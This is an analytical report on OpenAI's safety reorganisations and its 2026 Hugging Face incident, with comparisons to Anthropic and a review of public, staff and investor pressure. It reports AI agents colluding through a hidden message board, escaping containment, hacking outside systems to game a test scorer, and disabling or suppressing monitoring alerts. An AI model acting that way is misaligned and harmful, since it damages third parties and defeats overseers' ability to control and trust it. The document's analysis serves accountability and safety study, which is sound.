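An OpenAI spokesperson told several outlets, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," and said that the research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement all reported to Jain, "our head of safety". Engadget's *OpenAI denies disbanding its preparedness team* (2026) added that the only change to the team was that Scandinaro was no longer head of preparedness. Engadget apologized for its original story. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) carried the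 denial above its original text and noted that the Financial Times had not withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, specialists are in charge of separate subjects and Scandinaro is not running Preparedness. He stayed at OpenAI to work on the implications of AI systems that improve themselves, and nobody appears to have lost a job. The accounts still disagree about whether these specialists form a team. OpenAI's denial is right in substance if they share staff, plan tests together and write one assessment of each model, but the Financial Times is closer to the truth if they work in separate groups and share only a boss. OpenAI's statement is compatible with either arrangement. More than a year before July 2026, OpenAI had already described the work as distributed, so some of the change may be older.

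### Departures at Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Former OpenAI safety staff helped found Anthropic, which later hired both Leike and Schulman. But Anthropic has also lost safety staff. Schulman left after about six months for a startup founded by Murati. Scandinaro went to OpenAI, as did Tomek Korbak, who had worked on aligning language models. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, resigned in February 2026, and another researcher issued a public warning when leaving that September.

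In February 2024, Google DeepMind brought its safety teams together in a new organization called AI Safety and Alignment, shortly before OpenAI began breaking up its own safety teams. Geoffrey Irving, who had led one of DeepMind's alignment teams, left to direct research at the British government's AI safety institute, so the company lost his expertise to a body that tests its models.

This evidence doesn't show whether OpenAI loses safety staff at a higher or lower rate than its rivals. Comparing rates requires the number of safety staff at each company as well as the number who left, and the list of OpenAI's departures may be more complete because journalists have covered them so closely. Movement between labs also isn't necessarily bad for safety, since the field keeps a researcher's skills even though the company that loses the researcher is weaker.

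### How many people, and how much computing power

The available numbers count different things, so they can't be joined into a trend:

| Company and date | Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% of the compute secured by then, over four years | A promise to the Superalignment team |
| OpenAI, May 2024 | About 25 people | Superalignment's remaining staff when it closed |
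| OpenAI, August 2024 | About 16 people, down from about 30 | AGI safety staff, as Kokotajlo estimated |
| OpenAI, 2026 | About 200 people | Safety staff of every kind |
| Google DeepMind, August 2024 | Growth of 39% in 2023 and 37% so far in 2024 | The AGI safety team, as its leaders reported |

The figure of 200 comes from Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee and testified in 2026 at the trial of Musk's lawsuit against the company. The Verge's *About 200 people work on safety at OpenAI* (2026) lists the groups he described, which include the staff who build guardrails and run evaluations, the Preparedness and alignment teams, the people who write the rules for model behavior, and investigators. Kolter also said that other teams were doing some of the research that had belonged to Superalignment and AGI Readiness.

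Based on the LinkedIn data behind the count of "Pacing the Frontier" signers, OpenAI had roughly 10,600 employees in July 2026, and about 2% of them worked on safety. LinkedIn counts are rough, so the true share could differ somewhat, but it is unlikely to be anywhere near 20%. The table does not show that OpenAI's safety staff grew from 16 to 200 in two years, because Kokotajlo counted only people who worked on AGI safety.

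The figures cited here don't give the share of staff, computing power or money that Anthropic or Google DeepMind devotes to safety. DeepMind's growth rates don't include a headcount, and its safety team could have grown by 39% while shrinking as a share of the company. The percentage of staff who signed the letter, 9.8% at Anthropic and 3.3% at OpenAI, measures only how many were willing to sign.

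OpenAI's more recent statements about computing power are much less specific than its 2023 promise. After its models attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI wrote that it was investing "significantly more" compute in monitoring its models' written reasoning. In remarks quoted by Zvi, Altman said in August 2026 that the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and new monitoring systems. "A lot" is too vague to check against a budget. Monitoring and research also need separate figures, because a company that runs more AI agents needs more compute to monitor them, even if it gives its researchers no extra compute.

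OpenAI announced a $7.5 million grant to The Alignment Project, a fund for independent research created by the UK AI Security Institute. By August 2026, OpenAI's annualized revenue had passed $40 billion, enough to bring in $7.5 million in less than two hours. But the grant is large for independent alignment research, and it does not include whatever OpenAI spends on its own researchers.

### Two readings of the reorganizations

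One defense of OpenAI is that it has been moving safety work closer to the decisions it is meant to influence. After Superalignment closed, the company said it had moved the team's researchers into its broader research arm. Holmes, in *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, took this argument seriously, while granting that critics had good reason for doubt. The Next Web makes a similar case for splitting up Preparedness. A central team's warnings can be filed and forgotten, and its members may know less about a model than the engineers who build it. A biologist who works beside those engineers might spot a dangerous ability weeks earlier and get it fixed without a dispute.

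Superalignment's history gives this view some support. The team was separate and had a famous leader and a public promise behind it, but managers still turned down its requests. OpenAI's response to Astra also supports the view. The company slowed the model's release in August 2026, within weeks of the change to Preparedness, so its staff could evidently still raise an alarm that managers would act on.

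Critics reply that a separate team can press an unwelcome finding. Its leader has a reason to raise problems, since finding danger is the team's whole job, and outsiders know whom to ask afterwards. When the work is split by subject, each specialist may find a tolerable risk while nobody assesses the combined risk. A model that is fairly good at both hacking and improving other models might be far more dangerous than either specialist's report suggests.

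The chain of command makes this worse. Specialists now report to Jain, who reports to Glaese, who reports to Mark Chen, whose job is to produce better models. *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss* criticizes this structure and quotes Chen's explanation for it, that "we are training models at a much faster cadence" and release cycles have shortened. Faster releases are a decent reason to put safety staff closer to the engineers, but they also make every objection more disruptive, and each manager in the chain has a schedule to keep. Glaese knows the subject, since she also heads alignment, but she now has to weigh safety against her other research goals. In the 2008 crisis, banks whose chief risk officer reported directly to the board did better on average.

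The critics have the better argument about unwelcome findings, and the defenders about ordinary ones.

The Astra decision is the best available test of spreading safety work across product and research groups, but OpenAI has not said who made the decision. If a specialist inside one of those groups gave the warning and it reached Altman quickly, the new structure worked as its defenders hope. The case shows little about that structure if the finding came from people still working as the old Preparedness team, or if managers acted mainly because the Hugging Face attack had frightened them.

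Records from before and after July 2026 would be more informative than a single case. An auditor could compare how long a serious finding took to reach someone able to delay a release, how often that person acted on it, and how often managers refused requests for computing power. A fall in the number of objections could mean that engineers were fixing problems earlier or that specialists had stopped complaining. To tell which, the auditor would need to check whether anyone had already noticed the dangers that surfaced after release. It would also help to know whether a specialist can take a finding to the Safety Advisory Group without permission from Jain or Glaese.

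Staff who no longer have a team to speak for them rely more on the freedom to object individually. In autumn 2026 OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for allegedly mishandling sensitive information, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026). Wang had co-led the company's work on safety cases, and Korbak and Balesni had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack.

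In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied leaking to the press and said they believed they had acted within the scope of their jobs and the company's norms. They wrote that the firings had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly, and asked for clear rules on working with outside safety organizations. All three have an obvious interest in being believed, and a company may legitimately dismiss people who mishandle secrets. A confidential survey of the remaining safety staff, run by someone outside their chain of command, could show whether they have become more reluctant to report bad news.

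## The July 2026 Hugging Face attack and how OpenAI responded

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to. OpenAI, Hugging Face and a group of outside researchers published reports on the attack. The reports show, in some places day by day, what OpenAI's staff did as the company's models became dangerous.

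### What OpenAI was testing

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and use security flaws. To measure their full ability, OpenAI had turned off some of the safeguards it applies to its public models. In its first statement, OpenAI (2026) attributed the attack to GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable "pre-release" model. A week later it added that the second model, which did most of the damage, was a research prototype it had never meant to release.

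Some ExploitGym tasks may be impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), and agents stuck on those tasks looked for ways to cheat. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately, but they found a way to leave each other messages and reach the internet. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) counted about 1,200 agents on this improvised message board, about 700 of which joined the attack.

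The break-in at Hugging Face lasted from July 11 to July 13. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, gives about four and a half days, counting the whole campaign from its start inside OpenAI's test. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents also broke into OpenAI's own systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data.

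### The warnings before the attack

In a technical report published on August 26, OpenAI listed the warnings its staff had received:

| Date | What staff noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | One internal team saw an agent using a message board and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July 5 alert did not know about the board |
| June 27 | A security tool raised an alert, and on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym agents using the message board | Advised that OpenAI did not need to stop the test |
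| July 5 | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of a shared internal service | Took the service offline, repaired it and let the tests resume on July 7 |
| July 19 | A security tool flagged unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Stopped the ExploitGym runs and began a wider investigation |

The June 27 decision is the hardest to excuse because, two weeks before the break-in, on-call staff had already found the right test, seen that its agents were communicating, and considered whether to stop it. OpenAI has not explained their reasoning or said whether they consulted any safety researchers. Perhaps the communication looked like an odd but harmless trick by agents in a sealed environment. Stopping the run would also have had a definite downside, while the harm was still hypothetical.

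By July 5 two groups of employees had seen the message board, but the leaders responsible for the response didn't know it existed. They treated the problem as a security fault in one service. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI then restarted the tests, believing it had fixed the problem. The agents had a new message board by July 8.

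This is a fairly clear case of the problem of many hands, because the people with the authority to act lacked information that their colleagues had. But Dennis Thompson's test is whether executives should have foreseen mistakes of this kind. A company that tests hacking ability with some safeguards turned off can expect that someone will eventually have to recognize an escape, so it needs a rule about whom that person should tell.

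OpenAI also had automated monitors that might have caught the agents. It was already using them to read the written reasoning of models in many training runs and of most internal coding agents, which it considered its riskiest work. Someone had decided where the monitors would run and left out this test, even though it was designed to bring out dangerous behavior. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but that may be too optimistic because it refined its monitoring with the attack in mind.

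### How OpenAI found out and told the public

Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped it, and announced it on July 16 without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer worried about its own data. On July 20, OpenAI staff investigating the previous day's alert found Hugging Face credentials among files the company's agents had left behind, and linked the agents to the attack. OpenAI disclosed the link publicly on July 21, and Sam Altman called the attack "a significant security incident" (Fatimah, 2026, *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup*).

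OpenAI discovered its part in the attack a week after it happened and admitted it a day later. The Record questioned whether OpenAI would have identified the attack without Hugging Face's analysis. OpenAI probably would have learned something, since its own alert led it to the credentials, but it might not have learned how far the agents had got. *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, from a lawsuit by California Attorney General Rob Bonta, alleges that OpenAI claims to have learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. In OpenAI's account, its own alert came first and it initiated contact with Hugging Face. In both accounts, Hugging Face's staff stopped the attack on their company.

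The details came out more slowly. On July 24, Fortune (2026) quoted Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, who wanted far more information about the attack and about how AI companies use their own models internally. OpenAI gave its next substantial account on August 5 at Black Hat, a security conference where it had been invited to speak. Fortune (2026) noted that companies typically disclose such details in writing. The full written report came three weeks later. That is not long for an investigation of this size, but OpenAI had begun announcing new safeguards before outsiders could judge what had gone wrong.

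### What the investigations examined

OpenAI concluded that the agents were trying to cheat on their test and that its own training had sometimes rewarded similar behavior. It also conceded that staff had missed warnings. OpenAI wrote in its August 26 blog post that some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in the technical report published the same day it wrote that they "could have", which, unlike "should have", does not admit a failure.

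The independent investigators were Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research. They corrected part of OpenAI's first explanation, that the agents had broken in to steal test answers. They found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could make their cheating look legitimate. The agents had already worked out how to produce the answers within hours of finding each other. OpenAI's scorer didn't perform the check the agents were trying to fool, so these efforts could not have improved their scores.

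The correction matters for safety because these agents went on for days after they had the answers, while staff might expect a model that steals answers to stop once it has them.

The three investigators worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days and had about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and reasoning. They took no fee but used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. The investigators said OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. They also admitted that they worried their report might discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this worry affected some of their decisions about drafting and redactions, but they stood by their findings.

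The outside reviewers' agreement with OpenAI excluded the company's own investigation and its plans for preventing another attack. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* had already noted that the review would answer specific questions, not fully investigate root causes. The reviewers questioned OpenAI at length about its agents, but the agreement gave them no mandate to ask why its staff had let the test continue. The review included questions and a judgement, both of which are part of accountability as Bovens describes it, but the judgement was about the models.

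OpenAI's report is also incomplete. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, noted that it omitted the instructions researchers gave the agents. Without them, outsiders can't tell whether a careless prompt made the attack more likely.

According to CyberScoop, 15 state attorneys general wrote to OpenAI in August asking for more details, and Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena. A House subcommittee requested a briefing. European incident-reporting rules may not cover the internal model that carried out most of the attack, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*.

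### The first pause

Once OpenAI knew what had happened, it blocked all runs of ExploitGym on July 20. By July 25 it had halted all training and use of the research model behind the attack and of models derived from it. It also paused any research run in which a frontier model could execute code or use tools with internet access, then reviewed each kind of work before letting it resume.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned training run was still on hold at the end of the month. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* that OpenAI had never before paused development over safety.

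OpenAI told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically" and also cited the hacking ability of its unreleased Astra model. The dates make it doubtful that its written safety framework triggered the pause. If the two-week pause was over by August 18, it began no later than August 4, three days before OpenAI formally determined that Astra might have crossed the "Critical" threshold. Early evidence about Astra may have been enough to prompt the pause. But managers had also just learned that their agents had attacked another company, and that very likely influenced them.

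OpenAI reported that the pause caused "great cost and delays to frontier research" but did not give a total. Experts told Forlini that just the computing used to investigate the attack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. OpenAI also redirected staff to security and alignment.

The new monitoring adds an ongoing computing load, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the computing power used by the work being monitored. If agents in a training run occupy 100 chips, monitoring them takes about 20 more, or a sixth of the new total. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) described this as dedicating a fifth of a computing cluster to policing, which overstates the share. The figure is unrelated to the 20% that OpenAI promised its Superalignment team for research.

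OpenAI now requires this monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol has access to tools during training or testing. The monitors rely partly on the model's written reasoning, which does not always accurately reflect its motives. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged this risk, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

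The 30-minute rule OpenAI announced alongside the monitoring would probably have changed what happened on June 27. The June alert was real, so if OpenAI had classed it as severe, the on-call staff could not have dismissed it as a false alarm and should have paused the test. Later in August, OpenAI promised clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

### The second pause

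In August, OpenAI announced safeguards that included stronger isolation from the internet. On September 20, an agent in a training run got past the company's restrictions and reached a public chatbot. "Our safety case assumed that the model could not access the live internet," OpenAI wrote in a report quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models* (2026). OpenAI's kill switch also failed, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026).

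OpenAI stopped that run and later paused all other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models. It says the whole pause lasted from September 20 to October 1, although the wider halt seems to have begun several days after the escape. This was a better response than the one in June, because staff stopped all similar work after a single agent gained unauthorized access, without waiting for it to attack anyone. But the safeguard had failed within five weeks of the announcement, and OpenAI itself decided when the replacement was good enough for work to resume.

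OpenAI announced the pause on Friday, September 25, hours after disclosing that it was reviewing incidents from the summer in which its agents had behaved unexpectedly while searching US government websites. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that agents had found keys for accessing Department of Education data but gathered only public information. Other agents had taken freely available information from the Securities and Exchange Commission and posted it elsewhere online. Transluce, an AI evaluator, said that agents apparently from OpenAI had also tried and failed to hack into an Education Department website, but OpenAI had not confirmed this.

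Earlier that month, outsiders had exposed another incident, involving a wiki. In a statement published in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, OpenAI said it had considered the case similar to examples of misalignment it had already shared. It admitted that its disclosure practices "need to expand" and promised a framework. By late September it had introduced one and published six reports of concerning behavior. This is progress, but outsiders had already shown that OpenAI's earlier disclosures left out cases they thought the public should know about.

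In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* introduced the staged reviews and set out longer-term containment rules. Frontier training now runs with no live internet access, and the company's strongest models continually test the barriers. A central system can cut off a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, though this speed would have made little difference in June, when nobody gave such an order.

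### How many losses of control

In his November 16 complaint, Bonta alleges that OpenAI recently admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He also alleges that the company refused to give detailed information about all of these incidents and answered subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted communications.

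The number is hard to interpret without those details. It could include dozens of brief, harmless escapes, and Altman wrote in September that the Hugging Face attack was still the most severe event OpenAI had seen. It could also leave out incidents that OpenAI has not detected, because an agent that turns off its monitor may never be counted. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that, according to Bonta's complaint, OpenAI said in October that some agents it had deployed internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

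The Decoder reported in July that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants companies to log such cases and have independent researchers investigate, or at least review, the most serious. Meta has disclosed that one of its models hacked a real system during testing. Constellation Research's *OpenAI* cites a separate count by the UK AI Security Institute, which found 19 instances in which Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol attempted attacks. These counts can't show which company has the least control, because nobody has published a common definition of an incident or the number of test runs behind each figure, and a company that searches its records thoroughly will find more incidents.

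### Anthropic's incidents

Between July 30 and September 9, 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic judged the models' behavior misaligned rather than blaming the configuration error alone. It concluded that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in the four cases.

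A model that believes it is in a simulation has a better excuse than OpenAI's agents, some of which noted in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task and attacked it anyway. The comparison between the companies is less favorable to Anthropic, because its staff had left a connection open and told the models that nothing was real, while OpenAI's agents had to get past barriers, though weak ones.

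The two companies also drew different conclusions. In August, between the first and last of these disclosures, Anthropic argued that it did not need to pause its most capable models as long as its safeguards held. It may have been right, since a configuration error is easier to fix than agents that defeat security controls. But Anthropic was assessing its own models, its error and whether it needed to pause, and its candor about the models and the error doesn't establish that it was right about the pause.

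### OpenAI's reply and what remains unknown

OpenAI says the California lawsuit appears to single it out for a challenge that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson, Drew Pusateri, told Boone that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand and address the problem. He cited OpenAI's detailed technical report, the independent report, the company's stronger safeguards, and its new framework for identifying misaligned behavior. He also said OpenAI had engaged constructively with Bonta's office.

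Much of this is true. Other labs have had similar incidents, and few companies would let outsiders read more than a thousand transcripts of their worst failure. Every lab's models can misbehave, but that does not explain why OpenAI let this test continue after its staff had seen the warnings. The published reports cover the agents' decisions far more than decisions by the people in charge.

The pauses are good evidence that safety concerns can stop valuable work at OpenAI, but not that its safety staff can stop it themselves. OpenAI has not disclosed who proposed either pause, whether anyone wanted it to last longer, or who approved the restart. The board's Safety and Security Committee oversaw the review after the attack and received regular briefings, but OpenAI has not said that the committee ordered any of the work to stop. The company was also reorganizing its safety teams in July, which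 makes it even harder to tell who had the authority to stop work.

Outsiders would learn more from the reasoning behind the June 27 advice than from another account of the agents' behavior. Better monitoring may be enough if the on-call staff did not realize what they were seeing. But if they did realize and thought they needed a manager's permission to interrupt the test, OpenAI could have the same problem even with much better monitors.

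## Social and reputational costs for executives and companies

OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026 were its own decisions, but it made them while journalists, politicians and some of its own staff were criticizing it. For this kind of pressure to work, people must learn what a company has done, disapprove, and withhold something its executives want, such as labor, money, votes or respect. The executives must then change course to get it back. Any of these steps can fail. People can't disapprove of a skipped test they never hear about, and a company loses no money when customers disapprove but keep paying.

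To make developers more careful, public pressure must also hurt careless companies more than careful ones. Suppose a precaution costs a company *K* and reduces its losses from public disapproval by *D*. Reputation alone is a sufficient reason to take the precaution only if *D* is greater than *K*. No matter how angry people are, *D* is zero if they are equally angry with every AI company.

### Staff

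Employees are in the best position to impose social and reputational penalties on executives and companies, because they see more than outsiders do and are hard to replace. After OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit unless the board resigned, and Altman was back as chief executive within days. Employees of the leading labs have not made a threat on that scale over the safety of a model.

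In the text of the July 2026 "Pacing the Frontier" letter that Zvi reproduced, the signers ask the US government for help but don't threaten to refuse work or leave if it does nothing. The letter wasn't a revolt against management either. Altman said OpenAI had helped shape its wording, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

The letter may still make a later threat easier. John Schulman, the OpenAI co-founder who now works at the AI lab Thinking Machines, said it "helps establish common knowledge" about the possible need to coordinate, according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Common knowledge means that each signer knows the others are worried and knows that they all know this. A manager can easily replace one engineer who refuses to work on a model but would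 struggle to replace several hundred, and engineers have to find each other before they can refuse as a group.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, acted alone. He worked on pretraining, the first stage of building a model, and had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. On September 8, 2026, he announced that he was leaving the industry because both companies were "gambling with our lives". The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* reports that he called their safety work inadequate for the pressure they were under, rather than fake, and said private companies shouldn't be making this decision alone.

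Coxon left Anthropic after only four months, two months before any of his shares in the company would have vested. He told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that he therefore had nothing to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation, though he still owned shares in OpenAI. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He was warning about what racing would lead the company to do later, so critics had no particular decision to demand that it reverse.

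Evan Hubinger of Anthropic agreed with Coxon in a public reply and estimated the chance of extinction at more than 10%. He added that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence". Joe Benton, a co-author of the sabotage paper, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate". Because these replies came from the experts themselves, they did more than the resignation to undermine any claim that the experts had the problem under control.

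Coxon's post had more than 115 million views within about a day. According to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026), Jan Leike's similar post on leaving OpenAI in 2024 had 6.1 million, and Mrinank Sharma's on leaving Anthropic in February 2026 had about a million in its first two days. Lichtenberg thinks anger about data centers had made the audience receptive, and he also describes an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible because people keep repeating it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the size of Coxon's audience doesn't show that he was more credible than Sharma.

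Republican Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell" within about two days. Dario Amodei called for a slowdown four days after Coxon resigned, but OpenAI's chief scientist had made a similar call before the resignation. Anthropic's stock market listing went ahead that autumn.

In November, *Scoop* (Mills, 2026) reported in Axios that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be safely released. Mills drew on more than two dozen sources familiar with the internal debates. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others said the companies should stop training new models. Employees told her they feared executives would choose profits over safety, and several felt executives had lost touch with how severe the risks were.

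An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests. It said it had already delayed pretraining for a recent model to allow more security work.

The two companies together have roughly 16,000 employees, so two dozen sources can't establish how common these fears are. But unlike the signers of the July letter, Mills's sources criticized their executives anonymously and without the companies' support. If their fears are widespread, the companies could lose many employees, though so far they have mostly faced bad publicity.

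### The public

Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five surveys of Americans that used random samples and found more negative than positive views of AI in all of them. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 52% were more concerned than excited about AI, and 9% were more excited than concerned. In 2021, the ratio was about two to one. In a September poll by Quinnipiac University, 73% said they were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival.

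A majority of American voters lack confidence that AI executives will act for the good of society, according to *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms* (Johnson, 2026). Euronews reported that people trust the makers of AI even less than the technology (*AI has failed to win people's trust. Its makers?*, 2026). Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), which covers businesses in general rather than AI developers, found that 27% of Americans had at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31% in 2025. Among adults under 30, the share fell from 30% to 20%.

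Not every poll shows growing unease about AI, though. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found in early October that 46% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably, compared with 42% and 51% a month earlier. The change could be partly chance, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that Coxon's warning turned the country against AI.

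Navigator Research also found that more people use AI every week than view it favorably, so some people who don't view it favorably still use it regularly. Telling a pollster that you are "somewhat concerned" about human survival takes little effort and does not hurt an AI company.

In September 2025, Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office that lasted about a month. Michaël Trazzi held a shorter one outside Google DeepMind's London office and asked its chief executive, Demis Hassabis, to commit to stopping frontier development if the other major labs did the same. Neither company stopped its work. Ten months later, more than a thousand people in the industry signed a letter based on much the same idea, that companies might slow down together but not alone. It is unclear whether the protests influenced the signatories.

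Local opposition to data centers has cost the industry much more. Opponents blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth roughly $130 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to a Data Center Watch tally that Lichtenberg cites. That summer, the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, who had both welcomed the industry, moved to pause or restrict construction. But most of these opponents are worried about electricity bills and water, not extinction. Their campaigns may slow AI down, but they don't give any company a reason to test its models more carefully, because developers need the same buildings and power lines however good their safeguards are.

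### The November 2026 elections

Voters can elect legislators who will regulate AI executives, though they can't remove the executives themselves. In a poll by the Associated Press and NORC before the elections, 64% of adults said AI was developing too quickly, including 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans. However, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 39% trusted neither party to handle AI well, which made it difficult for worried voters to know whom to vote for.

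Democrats won both houses of Congress. Transformer, an AI policy newsletter, judged that AI did not seem to decide many votes outside some local races and ballot measures, though campaign groups that favored AI safety did well and the industry's own groups did poorly. CNBC counted 41 local measures on data centers, and voters sided against the industry in nearly all of them.

The elections may have affected politicians more than one would expect from the vote counts. By early December, Congress had three serious bills that would let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). None would override stronger state laws, and Hashim and colleagues call this "a remarkable shift in what's politically acceptable". But the president would normally have to sign any of them. When reporters asked Donald Trump about AI safety in September,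 he talked about beating China, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’*.

### Customers and investors

The clearest measurement of customers leaving an AI company comes from a dispute over military contracts. After Anthropic rejected the government's terms, hundreds of employees at Google and OpenAI signed a letter in early 2026 urging limits on military AI (TechRadar, *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*). OpenAI made a deal with the Pentagon, and Sensor Tower, a firm that tracks app use, found that US uninstalls of ChatGPT nearly quadrupled in a day. This shows that customers can react quickly, but the jump doesn't measure how many of them paid for the service or stayed away.

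There is no comparable figure for catastrophic risk. OpenAI's annualized revenue passed $40 billion within weeks of its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Any customers who left over the attack were too few to stop the company from growing.

Customers have a weaker reason to leave over catastrophic risk than over a defective product. Someone who stops using an unreliable chatbot gets better answers elsewhere, but someone who leaves ChatGPT for fear of extinction loses a useful tool and faces almost the same risk as before, because one subscription doesn't change what OpenAI builds. If they move to a rival, their money may just fund another frontier model.

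Investors have kept buying despite detailed warnings, including Anthropic's own, and they lose money when a company slows down. Axios reported in July that roughly 40% of the stock market was tied to expectations about AI, and that a record third of American wealth was in those shares. Many voters who tell pollsters that AI is moving too fast therefore have pension funds that would lose value if it slowed.

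### Grades for AI companies

Most people don't have time to read hundreds of pages of safety reports, so an index that grades the companies could help them decide where to direct their disapproval. The best known is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which covers nine companies. The institute collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas from published documents and a survey of the companies. Seven experts graded each company from A to F in each area, choosing their own weights for the indicators. The institute averages their scores and keeps each expert's grades confidential.

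Anthropic came first in the 2026 AI Safety Index with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4, according to eWEEK's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026). OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, both a C. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reported that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. DeepSeek, xAI and the French company Mistral all failed. No company scored above a C- in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling extremely capable AI.

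The panel includes campaigners as well as respected researchers such as Stuart Russell, co-author of the standard AI textbook, and the institute itself wants stricter rules. A panel of engineers from the companies would probably have graded more generously. The larger weakness is that the experts can judge only what a company publishes or chooses to tell them. They ranked OpenAI first for risk assessment using evidence collected up to June 3, 2026. In late May, an OpenAI team had already seen agents reach the internet without permission during a test, and in July agents from that test attacked Hugging Face.

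Most of the companies care enough about the index to cooperate with it. Five of the eight in the previous edition answered the institute's survey, according to Fortune (2025). But it is hard to find a practice that any of them changed because of a grade. While the institute was grading them, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped promises to pause. Several companies published fuller safety frameworks, but the institute links this to approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe.

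One possible exception is at OpenAI. The July index recommended that it assess the risks of internal deployment before staff start using a model widely, and in November OpenAI introduced a review at that point. But the Hugging Face attack happened between the two and would have been reason enough for the review. OpenAI has not adopted another of the index's recommendations, to end its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, which those leaders would have to approve.

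### How OpenAI dropped its non-disparagement terms

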